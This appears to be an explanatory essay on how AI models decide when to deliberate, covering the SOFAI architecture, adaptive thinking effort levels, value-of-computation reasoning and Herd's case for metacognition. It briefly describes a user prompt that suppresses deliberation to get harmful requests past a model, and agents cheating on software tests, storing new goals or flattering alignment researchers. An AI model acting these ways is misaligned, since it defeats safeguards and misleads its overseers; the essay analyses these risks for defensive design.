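Deliberating on every request takes time and costs money, and on some tasks it makes a model less accurate or less safe, so developers would like a model to deliberate only when it needs to. That requires recognising a risky case before deliberation starts. De Neys raised the same switch problem for people, who supposedly need System 2 to tell them when to turn on System 2. If dual-process theory is a good source of designs, it should help solve this problem.

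The benefit of deliberation depends on how often the trigger catches the requests that need it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model complies with 40% of subtly harmful requests when it answers at once and 10% when it thinks first. If the trigger catches 90% of these requests, the model complies with 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13% of them, close to the 10% it would reach by thinking every time. If the trigger catches only 30%, the model complies with 31%. Even if it then refused every harmful request it thought about, it would still comply with 28% of them, because it would answer the other 70% without thinking.

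### A fast solver, a slow solver and a controller

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, is an attempt by a group that includes Francesca Rossi of IBM to build the two systems into software. *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describes its three parts. Fast solvers propose answers from past experience and run automatically on every new problem. Slow solvers reason or search, and run only when the third part, a metacognitive controller, calls them. The controller is an ordinary program, named after metacognition, which means thinking about one's own thinking.

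They tested SOFAI on finding routes across a grid. Each move costs 4 points, breaking a constraint costs 50, and reaching the goal earns 10. The fast solver proposes a move, and the controller then works roughly as follows:

1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the lower of two numbers, the solver's confidence in this move and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint.
2. If trust is above a "risk aversion" setting and the route is scoring about as well as usual, it accepts the move.
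3. Otherwise, it checks whether there is time to run the slow solver, and accepts the move if there isn't.
4. If there is time, it calls the slow solver when the expected gain in score covers the cost in time. It adjusts this comparison according to how much the slow solver would have improved past routes.

This procedure isn't circular. The controller doesn't need to know the slow solver's answer, only how well each solver has done before.

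The results depend on the grids. The table shows two sets of tests in which a fast solver moved at random a quarter of the time.

| | Fast solver alone | Slow solver alone | SOFAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds of move penalised: average score | −453 | −208 | −122 |
| Four kinds of move penalised: average time | 1.3 ms | 236 ms | 70 ms |
| Three kinds of move penalised: average score | −424 | −40 | −104 |
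| Three kinds of move penalised: average time | 1.7 ms | 63 ms | 27 ms |

In the first set, SOFAI got a better score than either of its solvers alone. In the second, it took less than half as long as the slow solver but broke more constraints, 0.66 per route compared with 0.38. The controller called the slow solver for only about a quarter of the moves, and evidently missed some where the slow solver would have helped. With a fast solver that never moved at random, SOFAI did slightly better than the slow solver on these grids too.

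The risk aversion setting matters most for safety. Raising it from 0 to 1 cut broken constraints from an average of 1.75 per route to 0.94, and increased the slow solver's share of the moves from 22% to 34%. At 1, no level of trust is high enough for the controller to skip comparing costs and benefits. But the controller relies on whoever chose the setting to have already decided that a situation is dangerous.

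Other versions of SOFAI rely on an external check. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Human and Machine Intelligence* describes planning tests in which a language model was the fast solver and a conventional planning program, LPG, was the slow one. A validator simulated each plan from the language model, and the controller called LPG if the plan failed. The "slow" solver was actually faster, taking 0.66 seconds on average compared with 2.21 for the language model. It also always found a valid plan, while the language model found one 71% of the time. Together they took 2.44 seconds and always found a valid plan, but 76% of their plans were as short as possible, compared with about 46% for LPG alone.

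Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, applied the design to two language models. One task was to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. A program lists any clashes, the ordinary model tries again, and a reasoning model takes over if the attempts keep failing. On networks of 25 points, this system solved 42% of the problems, while the reasoning model alone solved 2%. But the reasoning model alone got no feedback from the program, which may explain much of the difference.

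A program can check a graph colouring by looking at each connection in turn, but no comparable program can reliably tell whether an answer about medicines will help someone poison a relative. If one existed, the developer could use it to block harmful answers directly and would have much less need to make the model deliberate.

SOFAI's other signal, the fast solver's confidence, is also risky as a safety trigger. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, choosing the responses in which models were most confident made harmful compliance more common. If a model confidently misread a harmful request as harmless, this signal would not prompt the controller to step in.

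### How current models choose

Developers first left the choice to users. Docker's guide to building agents, *Thinking / Reasoning*, lists budgets of 1,024 to 32,768 thinking tokens for older Claude models. Newer systems make more of the decision themselves. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), GPT-5.1 Instant decides when to think, and GPT-5.1 Auto routes each query to the model that suits it best.

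Anthropic calls its version adaptive thinking. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that Claude considers how complex a request is and whether deeper reasoning would improve the answer. The developer chooses an effort level. At the default, "high", Claude almost always thinks, while at "low" it skips thinking for simple tasks. At the two highest levels, it always thinks.

Complexity is a poor guide to risk. A hard chess puzzle is harmless, while a simple instruction like "delete the old backups" could be disastrous. The wording of a prompt can also change whether the model deliberates. Anthropic suggests that developers who want less thinking add instructions such as "When in doubt, respond directly", which is sensible for a trivia app but the wrong default for an agent that can move money. Users can also discourage thinking by adding "Answer directly without deliberating", and someone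 with a harmful request could presumably do the same. A developer who relies on thinking as a safeguard should therefore choose an effort level at which the model always thinks, and test whether a user's message can override it.

A poor choice of effort can be hard to notice. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its programming agent, from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program seem frozen. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that in internal tests, medium effort led to only slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. Users complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new default. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7 and called it "the wrong tradeoff". Two other faults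 made Claude Code worse, one from March 26 to April 10 and the other from April 16 to April 20, so lower effort can't explain all the complaints.

That episode concerned the quality of the work, not safety. Fu and colleagues' results suggest that choosing the wrong effort level could reduce safety, since low effort made gpt-oss-120b much less safe when a harmful aim was spread across a long document. A router that classified such requests by their innocent appearance would choose low effort. Unnecessary thinking can also do harm, since Qwen3-8B scored worse on questions about deception with thinking on. But the researchers set the effort in both experiments, so the results show the harm a wrong choice can do, not how often a model would make one.

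### The value of another thought

A different approach, which needs no second system, treats thinking as something an agent buys. The agent should keep thinking as long as the expected improvement in its decision is worth more than the thinking costs. Russell and Wefald developed this idea in AI research in 1991 and called the quantity the value of computation (VOC). De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, give a formula that amounts to this:

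VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max over *a*′ of U(*a*′ given *b*′)] − max over *a* of U(*a* given *b*) − cost(*c*)

Here *b* is the agent's current beliefs, *c* is a possible piece of thinking, and *b*′ is the agent's beliefs after that thinking. U is the expected value of an action given those beliefs. The first term is the value of the best action after thinking, averaged over the possible conclusions. The second is the value of the best action now. Thinking that can't change the action has no value.

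Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the folder holds the only copy of something worth $5,000. Deleting it immediately has an expected loss of $5. Asking an employee first would prevent the loss but use $8 of the employee's time, so if the agent doesn't deliberate further, it should delete the folder.

The agent could instead spend 10,000 tokens, or 40 cents at the price given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, thinking through the folder's history. Suppose this raises a warning for 80% of the folders that matter and 2% of those that don't. A warning then comes up about 2.1% of the time and raises the chance that the folder matters to nearly 4%, so the agent should ask. Averaged over all folders, asking after a warning costs 17 cents, and losing important folders that raise no warning costs $1.00. Thinking reduces the expected loss from $5.00 to $1.17,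 which leaves the agent $3.43 better off after paying for the tokens.

Now suppose the agent has to name a new file. The employee dislikes its first choice 20% of the time, and each change takes 50 cents' worth of their time. The expected loss is 10 cents, so spending 40 cents on tokens to deliberate would lose money even if the employee always liked the resulting name. Deliberating is therefore worthwhile only for the deletion, even though bad names are 200 times as common as disastrous deletions.

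The formula requires estimates that it doesn't provide. If the agent wrongly estimated the risk of deletion at 1 in 100,000, it would calculate an expected loss of 5 cents and delete the folder without deliberating.

An agent that judges each step of deliberation separately can also stop too early. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) use the example of a manager deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 unit, and failing to evacuate one that suffers serious damage costs 20. The manager initially gives each city a 10% chance of serious damage, so not evacuating has an expected cost of 2, and evacuating is better. One reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 5% and the expected cost to 1, the same as evacuating, so a single simulation has no value on its own. Two reassuring simulations lower the expected cost to 0.67,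 which makes staying the better choice. There is an 85.5% chance that both will be reassuring, so running the pair saves about 0.29 units on average. A manager who looks only one simulation ahead will never run the first. A model could likewise ignore a clue that is useful only in combination with another it hasn't found yet.

Calculating the value of every possible sequence of thoughts would take far too long, so Callaway and colleagues trained a program to estimate that value from quantities that are easier to calculate, including the value of one more step of thought and the value of knowing everything. In a test of choosing between options, the program achieved 99.1% of the best possible score, compared with about 91% for a method that looked only one step ahead.

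### Learning when thinking pays

People often have no time for such calculations either. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, propose that people learn to predict when mental effort will pay from features of the situation. In simplified form, their model predicts:

value of control = baseline + weighted features + weighted effort + weighted (features × effort) − cost of effort − cost of time

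Experience adjusts the weights. In an experiment by Bugg and colleagues, participants had to identify pictures while ignoring words printed with them. Pictures of some animals, such as cats and dogs, usually came with misleading words. Participants learned to exert more control when they saw those animals, even in new pictures. Recognising a cat was enough for them to know that the problem required effort, without solving it first. The model reproduced the main findings of five experiments on attention and control, and fitted them better than two simpler models of learning.

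This is a good answer to the switch problem where experience is a reliable guide. It can fail when features mean something different in combination. Lieder and colleagues describe an experiment in which people learned that certain colours and certain words each called for a particular effortful response. When such a colour and word appeared together, the easier response was rewarded, but people often still made the effortful one. The opposite case, in which each feature is harmless but the combination isn't, is more worrying for safety. Asking when a neighbour gets home may be innocent, and so may asking how to hide a GPS tracker in a car. A trigger that adds up separate warning signs could miss the danger when someone asks both.

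De Sabbata and colleagues used the value of computation to train language models. They rewarded a chain of thought for making the correct answer more probable and penalised it for length. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way was at least as accurate as one trained with a common method that rewards only correct answers, and it used an average of 146 output tokens instead of 215. It also reasoned less on easy questions than on hard ones. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly trained models to predict how much reasoning a problem would take before attempting it, an ability they don't inherently have.

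Neither method can be applied to safety unchanged. De Sabbata and colleagues' reward has no term for how much harm a wrong answer would do. A model trained on it would learn to use fewer tokens on tasks it usually gets right, which could include the folder deletion it gets right 999 times in 1,000. A safety version would have to weight each error by the harm it would do, and developers would have to estimate the severity of harms they have rarely or never seen.

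### Herd's case for better metacognition

In 2026, Herd extended the earlier proposal for reviewing an agent's plans into a broader argument about metacognition. People often catch themselves with thoughts such as "I'd better check that", and Herd thinks language models have fewer of these habits and use them less well. Better habits might stop an agent that is about to cheat on a software test or store a new goal in its memory, because it would notice that the step conflicts with most of its training and instructions. They might also make models less likely to flatter researchers who use them to study alignment.

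Herd cites a study in which Kargupta and colleagues compared the reasoning of 18 models with that of people thinking aloud. The models could do many of the things successful reasoners do, but often didn't do them when it would have helped. Prompting them to use a suitable kind of reasoning helped in some cases, but backfired almost as often. This suggests that developers may not be able to fix the problem with a better instruction.

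Herd acknowledges that the argument depends on the model having good values, because metacognition doesn't create them and would make a badly aligned model more consistently bad. Herd also worries that better metacognition would make models more capable and bring dangerous AI closer, and hesitated to publish for that reason. Herd tentatively concludes that improving metacognition faster than other abilities would probably help on balance. But a model that is better at spotting its own mistakes is also better at most paid work, so companies have good reason to build it, and it is hard to see how anyone would keep the other abilities from advancing with it.

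### What dual-process theory contributed

Dual-process theory shaped SOFAI's design as well as its terminology. The fast solver always runs first and the slow one runs only when called, as in the default-interventionist model. The design also draws on the idea that practice turns deliberation into habit. *Dual Process Motion Planning* (2026), which builds on SOFAI, describes using the slow solver's results to improve the fast one, so that the system needs less deliberation on recurring problems.

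But dual-process theory didn't supply the method for deciding when to deliberate. SOFAI uses past scores, an external checker, a setting that people choose and a comparison of the benefits of deliberating with the time and computation it takes. This last comparison is essentially the value of computation, which psychologists borrowed from AI research. Adaptive thinking in commercial models relies even less on the theory, since one network can think a little, a lot or not at all.

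The value of computation may explain why a mind would have two systems. In *A Rational Reinterpretation of Dual Process Theories*, Milli, Lieder and Griffiths argue that having more ways of thinking makes a mind more flexible but makes it harder to choose between them. Under some plausible conditions, the best compromise is one fast system that doesn't deliberate and one slower, more accurate system. In their account, the best number of systems depends on how varied the problems are and how hard it is to choose between systems, so a developer has no reason to assume that two is right for a language model.

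Developers can write ordinary code that requires a model to deliberate before any command that deletes files, sends money or contacts someone outside the company. This avoids having to work out whether each command is dangerous. It won't catch a harmful aim scattered through a long document, where recognising the risk takes much of the reasoning that the trigger is supposed to save. Until a signal that takes little computation proves reliable on long documents, the safer policy is to use high effort for all of them, despite the extra computation.
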